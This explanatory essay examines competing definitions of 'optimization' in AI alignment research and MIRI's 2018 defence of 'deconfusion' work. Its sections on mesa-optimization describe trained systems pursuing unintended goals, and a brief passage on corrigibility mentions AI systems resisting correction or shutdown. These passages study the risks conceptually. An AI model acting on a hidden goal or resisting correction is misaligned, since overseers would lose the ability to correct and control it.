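# Deconfusion as a defence of the many competing definitions in AI alignment

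## What does it mean that AI alignment has many competing definitions?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of its literature is conceptual. Researchers ask what an agent is, what it takes for a machine to have a goal, and how a system that optimizes something differs from one that merely does its job well. They have given many conflicting answers. "Optimization", "goal-directedness" and "corrigibility" each have several definitions in use. These definitions compete in the sense that, in at least some cases, whether the word applies depends on which definition is used.

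An outsider may take the many competing definitions as a sign that the field does not know what it is talking about. Some alignment researchers reply that their work is "deconfusion", a name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave its own research in 2018, and that a clear concept normally comes after a series of imperfect definitions.

### The problem, the institute and the forum

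Programmers of a machine-learning system choose an objective function, which is a formula for scoring how well the system does, rather than writing out its behaviour. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system until the score is high. But a high score in training is compatible with more than one goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in its training mazes is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward there. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

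Hubinger and colleagues split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what programmers want and the objective they specify. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that objective and the one the trained system uses, if it uses one. A maze agent that runs to red objects does little harm, but the founders of the field had in mind systems more capable than any human. MIRI considers human extinction the default result if companies build such systems before anyone has solved the alignment problem.

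MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to think that such AI would need to be aligned with human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, a decade before people called it "alignment". It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years on mathematical foundations. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work would succeed in time. MIRI now puts much of its effort into public outreach and policy, and argues for stopping AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment.

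Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Most of the early work was done at MIRI, which published an agenda for it in 2014. Textbook models of decision-making clearly separate an agent from its environment. Nate Soares's 2018 research update for MIRI describes the target as reasoning systems that are not separated in this way, that are smaller than the world they reason about, and that must reason about themselves even though their own parts may work against each other. The programme has continued without MIRI at its centre, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists new posts into February 2026. One of them, Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026), describes a research culture that grew up around MIRI, in which saying "we are confused about agency" is a common signal of membership.

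Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, classes the field as neither science nor mathematics. On the usual picture, a scientist needs a theory that fits the observations and predicts new ones, while a mathematician needs theorems that follow from axioms, whether or not the axioms describe anything real. But no measurement can refute a definition of "optimization" outright, and no proof can establish that it captures what people meant by the word. People can only try the definition on cases, and they bring different cases and different intuitions about them.

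Most of the definitions appeared on websites. The main one is the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site that anyone can read. It officially opened on 29 October 2018 and, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, replaced an Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015. It shares a database with LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and the LessWrong team runs both sites. When the 2021 version of the Forum's guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* appeared, between 50 and 100 members could post there without review. Everybody else could post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote the piece. Posts are published immediately, and readers vote on them in place of peer review. The guide calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet settled on common basic concepts and methods. A new definition therefore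 needs nobody's approval, and no editor requires its author to say what should happen to the old ones.

Soares uses "deconfusion" to mean reaching the point where "you can think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation has not reached that point. Research toward that point counts as deconfusion whether or not it has an immediate use. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page defines the word narrowly, as a branch of alignment research, and broadly, for any subject. Soares wrote that he would need to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if someone pushed him to explain what he meant by "optimization", and he took this as a sign that he was still confused about it.

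### Four proposals for one word

"Optimization" is a good word to test because it is used to explain why powerful AI is dangerous. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail attributes the danger to the ability of such systems to strongly optimize their environment. If the idea of optimization is vague, this explanation of the danger is vague too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure. It needs two ingredients: a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and a way of counting or weighing the possible outcomes. Take the outcome that actually came about, count every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the process hit. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

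optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes of equal weight, and a process is scored by the share of outcomes at least as good as the one it reaches. Each halving of that share adds one bit to the score. If the process reaches the best outcome, the share is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits, since 1,024 is two to the tenth power. If it reaches the eighth best, the share is 8/1,024, or 1/128, and the score is 7 bits. The worst outcome scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good. In a larger set of outcomes, a share of one in a million would score about 20 bits.

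One commenter pointed out that a program that climbs the only hill in a landscape gets the same score as one that finds the highest of many hills, as long as the two peaks are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the rarity of a result, not the effort of finding it. Another commenter objected to inferring the presence of an optimizer from a high score. If we knew that any optimizer nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome would be evidence that there was none, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

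Yudkowsky himself raised a worse difficulty. Any 30 coin flips produce some string of heads and tails, and if someone declares afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that string, it scores 30 bits. He therefore attached two conditions to the score. Supposing that an optimizer is at work must shorten the whole description of what happens, even when that description includes the optimizer's preferences, and there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. A coin that always lands heads, for example, can be described without supposing that it "wants" to land heads. Optimization is the better explanation when an observer who disturbs a system can no longer predict its intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Yudkowsky accepted that the test therefore depends on the observer, because a powerful enough mind could model a human being purely as moving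 parts.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticized a family of definitions, in which he included Yudkowsky's. They say that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap seems to qualify, because water is far more likely to stay in the bottle with the cap on. But the cap is just a rigid piece of material, and any optimizing was done by the person who designed it. Filan gave much of the credit for the example to Abram Demski, another writer on agent foundations.

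Filan conceded that the cap does not defeat Yudkowsky's full test, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "an optimizer" does. But he was uneasy with this defence, because a program that pursues its objective badly, in complicated ways that can still be predicted from its source code, should surely count as an optimizer. He therefore added the example of his liver. It is complex and hard to describe, and his bank balance depends heavily on it, since he would die and earn nothing if it stopped working. Yet it would be absurd to call his liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

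Filan had no replacement for the definitions he rejected, but he wanted one that people could check against the source code before running anything. His concern was that someone might train a neural network to earn a high reward and unknowingly get a network that itself optimizes for something slightly different. A test that stops applying once an observer can predict the system doesn't help, because anyone with the code can in principle compute what the system will do.

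Less than a year later, Hubinger and colleagues defined optimization by a system's internal workings rather than its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms qualify, as do learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a network's parameters. Bottle caps don't qualify because they run no algorithm. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. This is roughly analogous to evolution producing humans, who plan, as well as plants, which only carry out heuristics.

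The paper has a good argument against going by behaviour alone. For any object, one can make up an objective that it satisfies perfectly. A brick, for example, achieves the maximum possible score at behaving like a brick. The weak point is in a footnote, because Hubinger and colleagues ultimately fear a system that pushes towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and they only assume that search gives a system enough structure to do that. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

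Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system rather than an optimizer. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from any starting point within a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes whatever is being optimized, along with the thing doing the optimizing, if there is one.

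Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0, works out the slope of an error function at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone uses a debugger to change the current guess to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer a little later. Few programs would recover from a change like that. The basin, meaning the range of guesses that lead to this answer, has edges, as Flint says all basins do. With the step size in the essay, almost any positive guess below about 15.8 leads to the square root of two. The program gets stuck at exactly zero, where the slope is flat, and a small negative guess leads to minus the square root of two.

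Under this definition, a growing tree is an optimizing system but a satellite is not, because a satellite stays in its new orbit after a nudge. Flint declines to answer yes or no to Filan's question about the liver. The person and the economy around them together form an optimizing system in which money accumulates, and asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint also treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes it a stronger one.

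A review posted under the essay welcomed the approach but doubted how far it extends. The concept is known in dynamical systems theory as an attractor, as Flint had more or less said. The reviewer's main complaint was that it leaves out learning, the ability to steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one you are in. An account of AI risk based on Flint's definition would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which also move towards a narrow set of end states but call for quite different remedies.

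### Four objects and their verdicts

Take a bottle cap, a thermostat, a ball settling in a bowl, and a chess program that searches through moves. With some freedom in how one counts the outcomes, each of them can earn the same 10 bits on Yudkowsky's formula:

- The cap is on a half-litre bottle in a closed cupboard of 512 litres. A water molecule free to wander would be in the bottle one time in 1,024. For keeping that single molecule in, the cap scores 10 bits, and it scores vastly more for all the water.
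- The thermostat controls a room whose temperature could otherwise fall with equal likelihood in any of 32 one-degree bands. If the room is in the right band at two separate readings, that is one combination out of 32 × 32, or 1,024.
- The ball comes to rest on a patch at the bottom that takes up 1/1,024 of the surface of the bowl.
- The chess program picks the best of 32 legal moves, and then does so again.

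The formula alone therefore rates all four equally, while the other definitions distinguish between them. The table lists Yudkowsky's bare score separately from his full test because the two give different results. Filan has no column because he offered only an objection and a wish.

| | Score in bits, alone | Score in bits, with no simpler description available | Internal search on an explicit objective | Return to a small target set despite disturbance |
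|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes, together with the room |
| Ball settling in a bowl | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes, together with the bowl |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, for an onlooker who cannot foresee its moves | Yes | Yes, together with the board and a weaker opponent |

The bottle cap is the easiest case. Filan, Hubinger and colleagues, and Flint all want a definition of optimisation that excludes it, for different reasons. Flint's reason is that the water only stays where it was. The set of starting configurations is no larger than the target set, and a water molecule that somebody moves outside the bottle has no tendency to go back.

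The chess program is nearly as easy a case, but the definitions admit it for such different reasons that their agreement may be luck. It satisfies the search definition because of what happens inside it. Under Flint's definition, it counts because its play tends towards a win from many positions and whatever the opponent replies, regardless of whether it searches. That tendency disappears against a stronger opponent. The result of Yudkowsky's full test depends on who is observing. He remarked that chess might look pointless to a much greater mind, which could solve it with a simple program. A commenter argued that because a program already existed that played provably correct checkers, the same reasoning implies that checkers requires no optimization power at all.

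The main conflict between the definitions is over the thermostat and the ball. The search definition excludes both, Flint's includes both, and Yudkowsky's test could go either way. "It switches the heating on below 20 degrees" and "it rolls downhill" are short mechanical descriptions, which counts against calling either object an optimizer. But someone who keeps opening windows or flicking the ball will fail to predict the path and still predict where things end up, which is when Yudkowsky thought optimization was the better explanation.

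*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) gives a reason to take the dispute about thermostats seriously, because it distinguishes selection from control. Selection means trying out many candidates, evaluating each and keeping the best, as an algorithm does when it searches for good network weights. Control means acting well along the one path that events actually take, with no chance to go back, as a heat-seeking missile does. An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature but compares no alternatives, so it meets only half of the definition of an optimizer as a system that searches for ways to meet an explicit objective. Demski groups plants with thermostats, though plants are far more complex, and places guided missiles close by. A missile may have a simple model of the world and an explicit objective, but it is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition if it steers by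 formula without searching. A chess program is a controller over the course of a game and uses selection to choose each move.

Demski did not think it was obviously right to restrict "optimizer" to selection. A trained system might use control alone to optimize powerfully for the wrong thing, which could cause severe misalignment without any plan to deceive. If so, the search definition excludes some systems people should worry about. Flint's definition includes them, along with the ball, the tree and, if the reviewer is right, the pandemic. Demski thought someone might devise a measure of "control power" that would score bottle caps very low and thermostats high, but he did not devise one himself, and he ended his post still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control.

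Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the definitions apply to different kinds of thing. Yudkowsky scores an outcome, Hubinger and colleagues classify an algorithm, and Flint classifies a whole physical system. It is consistent to hold that a ball is not an optimizer and that the ball and bowl together are an optimizing system. Flint says explicitly that we should not expect the question "is X an optimizer?" always to have an answer. The definitions can coexist as long as everyone uses the full phrases, but in practice people just say "optimization". "Strong optimization is dangerous" could then be a claim about planners that search or about anything that returns to its course after a push, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

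Writers also disagree about goal-directedness and corrigibility. Goal-directedness is the quality of having a goal and acting on it, and they dispute whether an observer can identify it from a system's behaviour or has to examine the system's internal workings. Some use corrigibility to mean only that an AI system doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down, while others use it for a broader disposition to keep people informed and in control.

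### Exploration or churn

People can read such a table as exploration, where later definitions settle, replace or connect earlier ones, or as churn, where new definitions keep appearing but none is retired, connected to the others or put to use.

The four proposals give some support to both readings. Although this literature has no referees, the writers had plainly read one another. Hubinger and colleagues took up Filan's bottle cap example and built their definition to exclude it. Demski replied to them directly, and his distinction explains why a chess program passes their test and a thermostat fails it. Flint worked through both of Filan's cases by name and explained that he looks for robustness to disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky looks for an improbable result.

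On the other hand, it is hard to find a definition that anyone has given up. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several ways of measuring optimization, starting with Yudkowsky's proposal, which was by then fifteen years old, in the hope that optimization might turn out to have a universal scale, as information did. Such a survey could be the last step before somebody connects the rival measures, or it could equally be a sign that the field has no way of dropping any of them.

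In a later review of his own post, Filan still endorsed what it said, but to his knowledge nobody had produced the definition it asked for, one that would let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer. He also did not think the post had started a fruitful public conversation. The search definition partly meets his request because it names a structure to look for, but it includes no procedure for finding that structure in the weights of a trained network. Dovetail, a group that still counts a definition of optimization among its core research problems, treats defining optimization and detecting it as separate tasks. A formal definition would settle whether a given system optimizes, but people might be unable to apply it in practice, so the group is also looking for workable tests that rely on approximations.

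## What did MIRI claim for deconfusion in 2018?

MIRI set out its case for deconfusion in a long research update in November 2018, less than a month after the Alignment Forum officially opened. Nate Soares signed it, though other staff wrote parts of it. He wanted to tell supporters why the institute had started a new line of research, why it would keep most of the results private, and why good programmers should join. He was not answering complaints about competing definitions, and the search definition of "optimization" and Flint's did not exist yet.

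### The argument step by step

Soares returns to several of his points more than once. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Whoever builds smarter-than-human AI will have to aim it. Such systems will bring enormous optimization to bear on real problems, and the stronger that force is, the more precisely people need to understand what they are doing with it.
2. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are not precise enough for this, even in the hands of researchers who care a great deal about safety.
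3. Developers can get to smarter-than-human AI without better concepts. Evolution produced human brains with no model of what it was doing, and humans went on to pursue aims of their own, with ice cream and birth control among the results. Huge amounts of training could produce the same mismatch in an AI system.
4. People have escaped from comparable confusions before, when somebody turned private intuitions into concepts that others could learn.
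5. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, because certain confusions cannot clear up until others have.
6. Small communities have often done work of this kind.

Soares concluded that MIRI should go straight at the core research problems and leave outreach to others.

Soares's evidence that today's concepts are too weak comes partly from his own trouble explaining "optimization" and partly from a puzzle about game-playing programs. Nobody needs to worry that Deep Blue or AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power they get, because they reason about a board and not about the world. But it is unclear what reasoning about the world means. It can't require that a system's list of possibilities literally include reality, since ancient humans reasoned about the world without knowing any physics. It might mean having a small internal model of the whole of reality, but then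 someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares leaves the question open and suspects that it is itself confused.

The puzzle shows that the concept is vague, but not that engineers have to repair it before they can build a safe system. To support that further claim, Soares points to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky set in a world that is trying to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso assumes that pilots will point the rocket's nose at the Moon and steer. Beth is trying to work out how an imaginary cannon could fire a ball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. She doesn't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but she argues that a person who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so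 it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

Beth also explains that she insists on mathematics because, when ideas are precise enough, one person can say what a design would do in some situation, another can show that it would do something else, and the first can fix the design. That is a good reason to formalize ideas even if the formulas never describe a real rocket. But the dialogue is weak evidence about AI. Yudkowsky could put a missing science of orbits into the story because he knew that there was one, and MIRI's critics doubt that minds have an equivalent.

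Soares relies on history to argue that confusions can be cleared up. For example, Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena, but could pass on his intuition only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the content in a few equations. If the historical examples hold up, they show that understanding can become teachable. But Soares thought MIRI had a deadline, and the examples are weaker evidence that understanding will become teachable in time.

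Soares also gives an example from MIRI's own subject, writing that conversations about AI risk went in circles in 1998. People said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that someone could simply unplug a dangerous machine, and even those who took the risk seriously said things that sound confused today. Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip all that by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares believes that machine-learning scientists began to take the subject seriously only after its advocates had clarified their own thinking. That may be so, but machine learning improved enormously in the same years, which could also explain the scientists' interest. It is more telling that people learned which arguments fail, and why, without needing a formal definition of "intelligence".

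### How would anyone know that it was working?

Soares was encouraged that lines of research that had looked unrelated turned out to be connected. For example, while working mainly on the new directions, he came across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how a system can rely on the successors it builds. He also said that next steps were easier to see in the new work than in the old. MIRI could therefore hire people whose research taste was less close to its own, and excellent engineers could now contribute where previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could. He expected the results to eventually "distill", or become short enough to teach, though most of his colleagues did not expect anything as compact as Maxwell's equations.

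Outsiders can check some of these signs. They can check a solution to a stated problem once it is published, and Soares promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". They can also check whether newcomers can pick up the work. But only insiders can tell whether a line of research feels as if it suggests its own next steps. Soares admitted that, for the moment, people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding allowed anyone to do. He added that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats indicate progress, but he did not describe them.

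He also raised the difficulty that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated. He knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could announce "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", and he apologized that his own academic papers poorly explained what had confused him. A reader who sees only the final statement can't tell whether it took an afternoon or five years to reach.

His fullest example of a success is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. It is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi would sensibly give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that it is a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, and textbook probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what it knows. That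 reasoner gives the claim a probability of either 0 or 1, so the textbook theory cannot explain why mathematicians sensibly call an unproved conjecture "probably true". Any real machine has the same problem as the mathematicians, because it has limited time to work things out.

Logical induction describes a reasoner that does not know all the consequences in advance and improves its probabilities as it computes. Demski has described this as a change of perspective, in which rationality becomes a matter of how a reasoner improves rather than an ideal it falls short of, and its probabilities become consistent with one another only in the limit. The procedure requires a massive amount of computing power. Machine-learning researchers don't use it, and Soares says they were never meant to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do this,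 even in principle, and now they could. He called the paper an artifact of that change, more interesting as evidence of it than for any one theorem or algorithm. He also said the paper gave only part of the answer.

This is the best evidence in the update that "deconfusion" refers to something real, because there is a clear before and after. But "optimization" is an awkward case for the same test, because Yudkowsky had written down a measure of it in 2008 and Soares still counted himself confused about the word ten years later. Being able to write down a theory is a great advance when there was none before, but once there are several, people also need to know which to use for what, or why they conflict, and they can't learn that from another theory.

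### Private notebooks and rival definitions

In the update, Soares never treats rival definitions of a word as a sign of progress, though a few passages come close. He remarks that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because isolation makes it easier to "develop a new way to factor the phenomenon" without translating every idea into the language that others use. This is a reason to let someone work out a new definition alone, but it gives no reason to expect five such definitions to be better than one. He also recalls in a footnote that MIRI had wanted to fund other approaches to alignment, but those are different research programmes, not different meanings of a term.

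Soares's list of MIRI's past achievements includes "timeless decision theory and its successors", the successors being updateless and functional decision theory. This series of theories about one subject looks like exploration, but Soares doesn't say that the number of theories was part of the achievement. One of his examples of the problems MIRI hoped to illuminate is whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer. Nobody can prove such a limit without first settling on a way to measure optimization.

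Soares wrote that most of MIRI's research at the time was a form of rambling, comparable at best to Faraday's journal. The comparison offers some support to a defender of imperfect definitions, because Faraday's notes were worth writing even though practical scientists did better to wait for Maxwell. But it also makes the value of the notes depend on someone later distilling them, and Soares saw little use in sharing half-confused thoughts widely before then.

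MIRI made most of its research private by default. Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. One reason was that writing up results takes time away from research. Another was that a better understanding of optimization might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Interval arithmetic carries an upper and a lower bound through a calculation, which shows users how large the error can be without making any computation faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's results were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognize a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a given insight would resemble. Researchers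 who worried about this while thinking had begun to shy away from ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

He also listed the policy's downsides. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism, persuade donors and collaborate with outsiders who were also pursuing deconfusion, and it would have the bother of keeping secrets. Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked to the update on LessWrong, where a commenter, TurnTrout, gave an example. He was planning a dissertation on corrigibility and related subjects, and expected to be frustrated if he ended up duplicating insights MIRI already had. He still thought the policy might be beneficial.

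Under this policy, outsiders cannot use MIRI's unpublished definitions to settle disputes between competing definitions, or to replace or connect them. Soares did recommend the Alignment Forum to readers who wanted to learn about the field. But people there exchange unfinished definitions in public, which is close to the opposite of what he planned for MIRI's own unfinished work. Anyone defending that exchange therefore needs an argument that he did not supply.

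John_Maxwell, one of Bensinger's commenters, came closer to defending the competing definitions. He cited an account of how NASA has three teams write the same software independently and goes by majority vote when the programs disagree, because all three are unlikely to have a fault in the same place. He suggested that competing approaches to optimization might protect safety researchers in a similar way. At best, researchers could combine the strengths of every approach, and at worst they could pick the best one. He added that this works only if researchers can put aside their egos and their preference for their own ideas, which he called a big if. The comparison also depends on the teams starting from the same specification, as NASA's do, and people who define "optimization" disagree about what the specification is.

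The same commenter thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning, the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest point of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent that changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. He doubted the two senses had much in common beyond their connotations. Demski's distinction between selection and control, published the following year, is partly about the same difference.

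### Four cases for the research

Even sympathetic readers found it hard to say exactly how this work was supposed to make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sorted the answers into four cases. "Highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD, is another name for MIRI's work on agent foundations. The paper developed from *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), a post by Issa Rice on which several people in the dispute commented. The four cases are:

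- **Incidental utility.** The research helps people understand some topics that matter for safety. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps to identify ways in which AI systems could fail through flawed decision procedures.
- **Deconfusion.** People have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are badly confused about agency. Becoming less confused will help them avoid, detect and fix safety problems.
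- **Precise specification.** The research will produce a theory exact enough for people to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- **Prediction.** The research will produce a theory exact enough for people to take any agent, including an opaque neural network, and foresee roughly how it will act.

Rice and Manheim use logical notation to separate precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how an AI system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction needs a theory that makes it true of all of them (∀x P(x)). Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said he was working towards it and compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Without statistical mechanics,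 physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they would get almost nowhere. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on riceissa's post, thought the goal too ambitious because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable.

The cases differ in what they imply about competing definitions. Specifying an agent precisely requires a theory that works, after which its rivals can be discarded, while predicting every agent requires a theory that covers them all. On Rice and Manheim's account, only deconfusion can succeed with an imprecise final theory or none. A researcher could therefore compare several definitions and come away thinking more clearly without ever choosing among them. This leaves room for the defence, although it comes from their 2022 reconstruction and not from Soares. But the deconfusion case, like every case except incidental utility,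 also includes the strong claim that alignment is impossible without this research. One can reject that claim and still accept that clearer thinking helps.

### Objections and replies

Richard Ngo objected that other kinds of research also make people less confused, including work on machine-learning safety and perhaps cognitive psychology. In a comment on riceissa's post, he wrote that he was very excited about deconfusion in general but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. He also conceded that some of his earlier criticisms had missed what MIRI's researchers believed, because critics first had to work out the researchers' position for them.

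One such dispute was about how exact a theory of reasoning can be. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced that phrase in September 2018 for a mindset that treats intelligence as more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, but nobody has a comparable formula for calculating fitness from an organism's basic traits. Demski replied that he did not believe in a true rationality "out there in the world", or in a true decision theory or notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even without those beliefs, and because safety work seemed fairly hopeless while he was that confused.

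Demski's reply defends the research against one objection, and it allows several definitions, since none of them has to be the true one. It also removes a reason to expect those definitions to converge. If there is no single correct notion of rationality to discover, rival definitions may still turn out to be equivalent, but this isn't guaranteed.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, worried instead that people can use an imprecise theory to say helpful things about whatever it directly describes, but can rarely build on it when the goal is two or more steps removed. MIRI's theories would have to improve machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI, and he thought that chain was already too long. He made an exception for deconfusion that is directly about AI safety. He wrote under riceissa's post that it was "important and great" that people had seen through the idea of just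 unplugging a dangerous AI. By his standard, Hubinger and colleagues' search definition should be more useful than logical induction, because it is about networks that people might train.

Shah's argument depends on what "precise" means. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can scale to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection. Manheim had criticized this definition in a comment on the original post, arguing that every added level loses accuracy and that a precise theory is one that lets people measure the loss. The joint paper still uses the old definition. Under Manheim's definition, the number of levels matters less than whether anyone can estimate the errors across them, and MIRI had no such estimates for its own chain of levels either.

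In 2017 Daniel Dewey of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made the best-known criticism from a funder. It is mainly an objection to precise specification, and Rice and Manheim classify it as one. Dewey pointed to two mathematical ideals that resemble MIRI's work, Solomonoff induction (a perfect but uncomputable method of prediction) and AIXI (an agent built on it). Neither seemed to have been applicable to real AI systems. He suspected that a complete set of axioms for good reasoning would also be too demanding for any practical machine. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that this research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

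Soares had answered in 2017 that MIRI did not expect each piece of theory to prevent a particular failure. A basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for instance, would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, and so help with deception, unstable goals and other problems at once. If this is right, Dewey was wrong to look for a particular failure that each result would prevent. But it also makes the research harder to assess, because it is difficult to name a failure that would count against it.

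Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made a similar defence in comments on adamShimi's post *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). He wrote that HRAD had always been about deconfusion and that MIRI had done "a terrible job of articulating this". He said its researchers had tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI and immediately ran into problems with self-reference and counterfactuals, so they tried to resolve these and return to the sketch. He did not expect the eventual approach to look like decision theory. He compared the situation to being confused about whether a computer could play chess at all. Someone that confused is badly placed to find a good design for a chess program, even if the final design draws little on the proof that chess is computable.

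Adam Shimi shared the aim of deconfusion but was not wholly persuaded. He still had the impression that MIRI was working out how to build a perfectly rational AI more than an aligned one, and he doubted there was time to solve all the necessary problems. He also thought formalization could look misleadingly serious, because a mathematical model looks so much more like research than the vague intuition behind it that people can forget they were trying to understand the intuition. He and others had come away from MIRI's work believing they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all.

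Bensinger's earlier reply to riceissa had partly addressed this. He accepted deconfusion and precise specification as roughly right, but did not think anyone could achieve prediction in the critical period when advanced AI is new. He thought mathematics would probably also improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning and show them that some of their high-level concepts had been the wrong ones. He was speaking for himself, since MIRI's researchers disagreed about the most likely route to aligned AI. He also thought it was generally hard to say what becoming less confused will look like while one is still confused.

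## Why would anyone expect many definitions on the way to a clear concept?

Soares gave no reason in 2018 to expect rival definitions of the same word, but people in the field have since defended a similar expectation, and he later added an argument himself. There are four separate defences: early definitions are rough, so a young subject will have many of them; many people searching at once are more likely to find a good one; different purposes call for different definitions; and a failed definition still teaches people something.

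These arguments imply different things about what should happen to the definitions later, but they are easy to confuse because they all lead to the conclusion that nobody should worry about the number of definitions. Most of the people who made them were also defending a variety of approaches to alignment. A definition is only one part of an approach, so applying what they wrote to a word like "optimization" takes a further step.

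### Early stage

The simplest defence is that the field is young. According to a page about deconfusion on Michael Keenan's GitHub site, agent foundations researchers have strong intuitions that they should be able to define certain formal objects and prove properties of them, but they have not yet succeeded because they are still very confused about how to think about the subject. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats the wide diversity of views as the main symptom of a field without a paradigm. Nearly every senior researcher has a different research direction and a different idea of the core problem.

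This explains why there are many definitions now, but it gives no reason to expect fewer later, since a field can stay unsettled indefinitely. Soares offered a reason in 2022, when he described how he thought technical fields often advance. People build up a subject around framings and concepts that are subtly bad. The next generation learns enough technique from them to grasp the problem, is young enough to approach it in a new way, and invents better concepts to replace the old ones. Soares thought he saw this pattern in the history of analysis, meta-mathematics and quantum physics. If he is right, rough definitions are useful because the next generation learns from working with them.

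If the early-stage defence is right, the number of competing definitions in use should fall. A refined definition should give the right answer wherever the old one did and correct some of its errors, and people who used the old one should switch to it.

*Confusion isn't going away* argues, however, that although people become less confused about any particular question, their interests grow along with their understanding, so there is probably no broad tendency for confused thinking to disappear. If everybody accepted Demski's distinction and said "selection" or "control" instead of "optimization", there would be two words to define instead of one, and perhaps more definitions in total, even though people had made progress on the original question. A defender therefore has to make the prediction about a question fixed beforehand, because otherwise any dispute that survives can pass for a new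 one.

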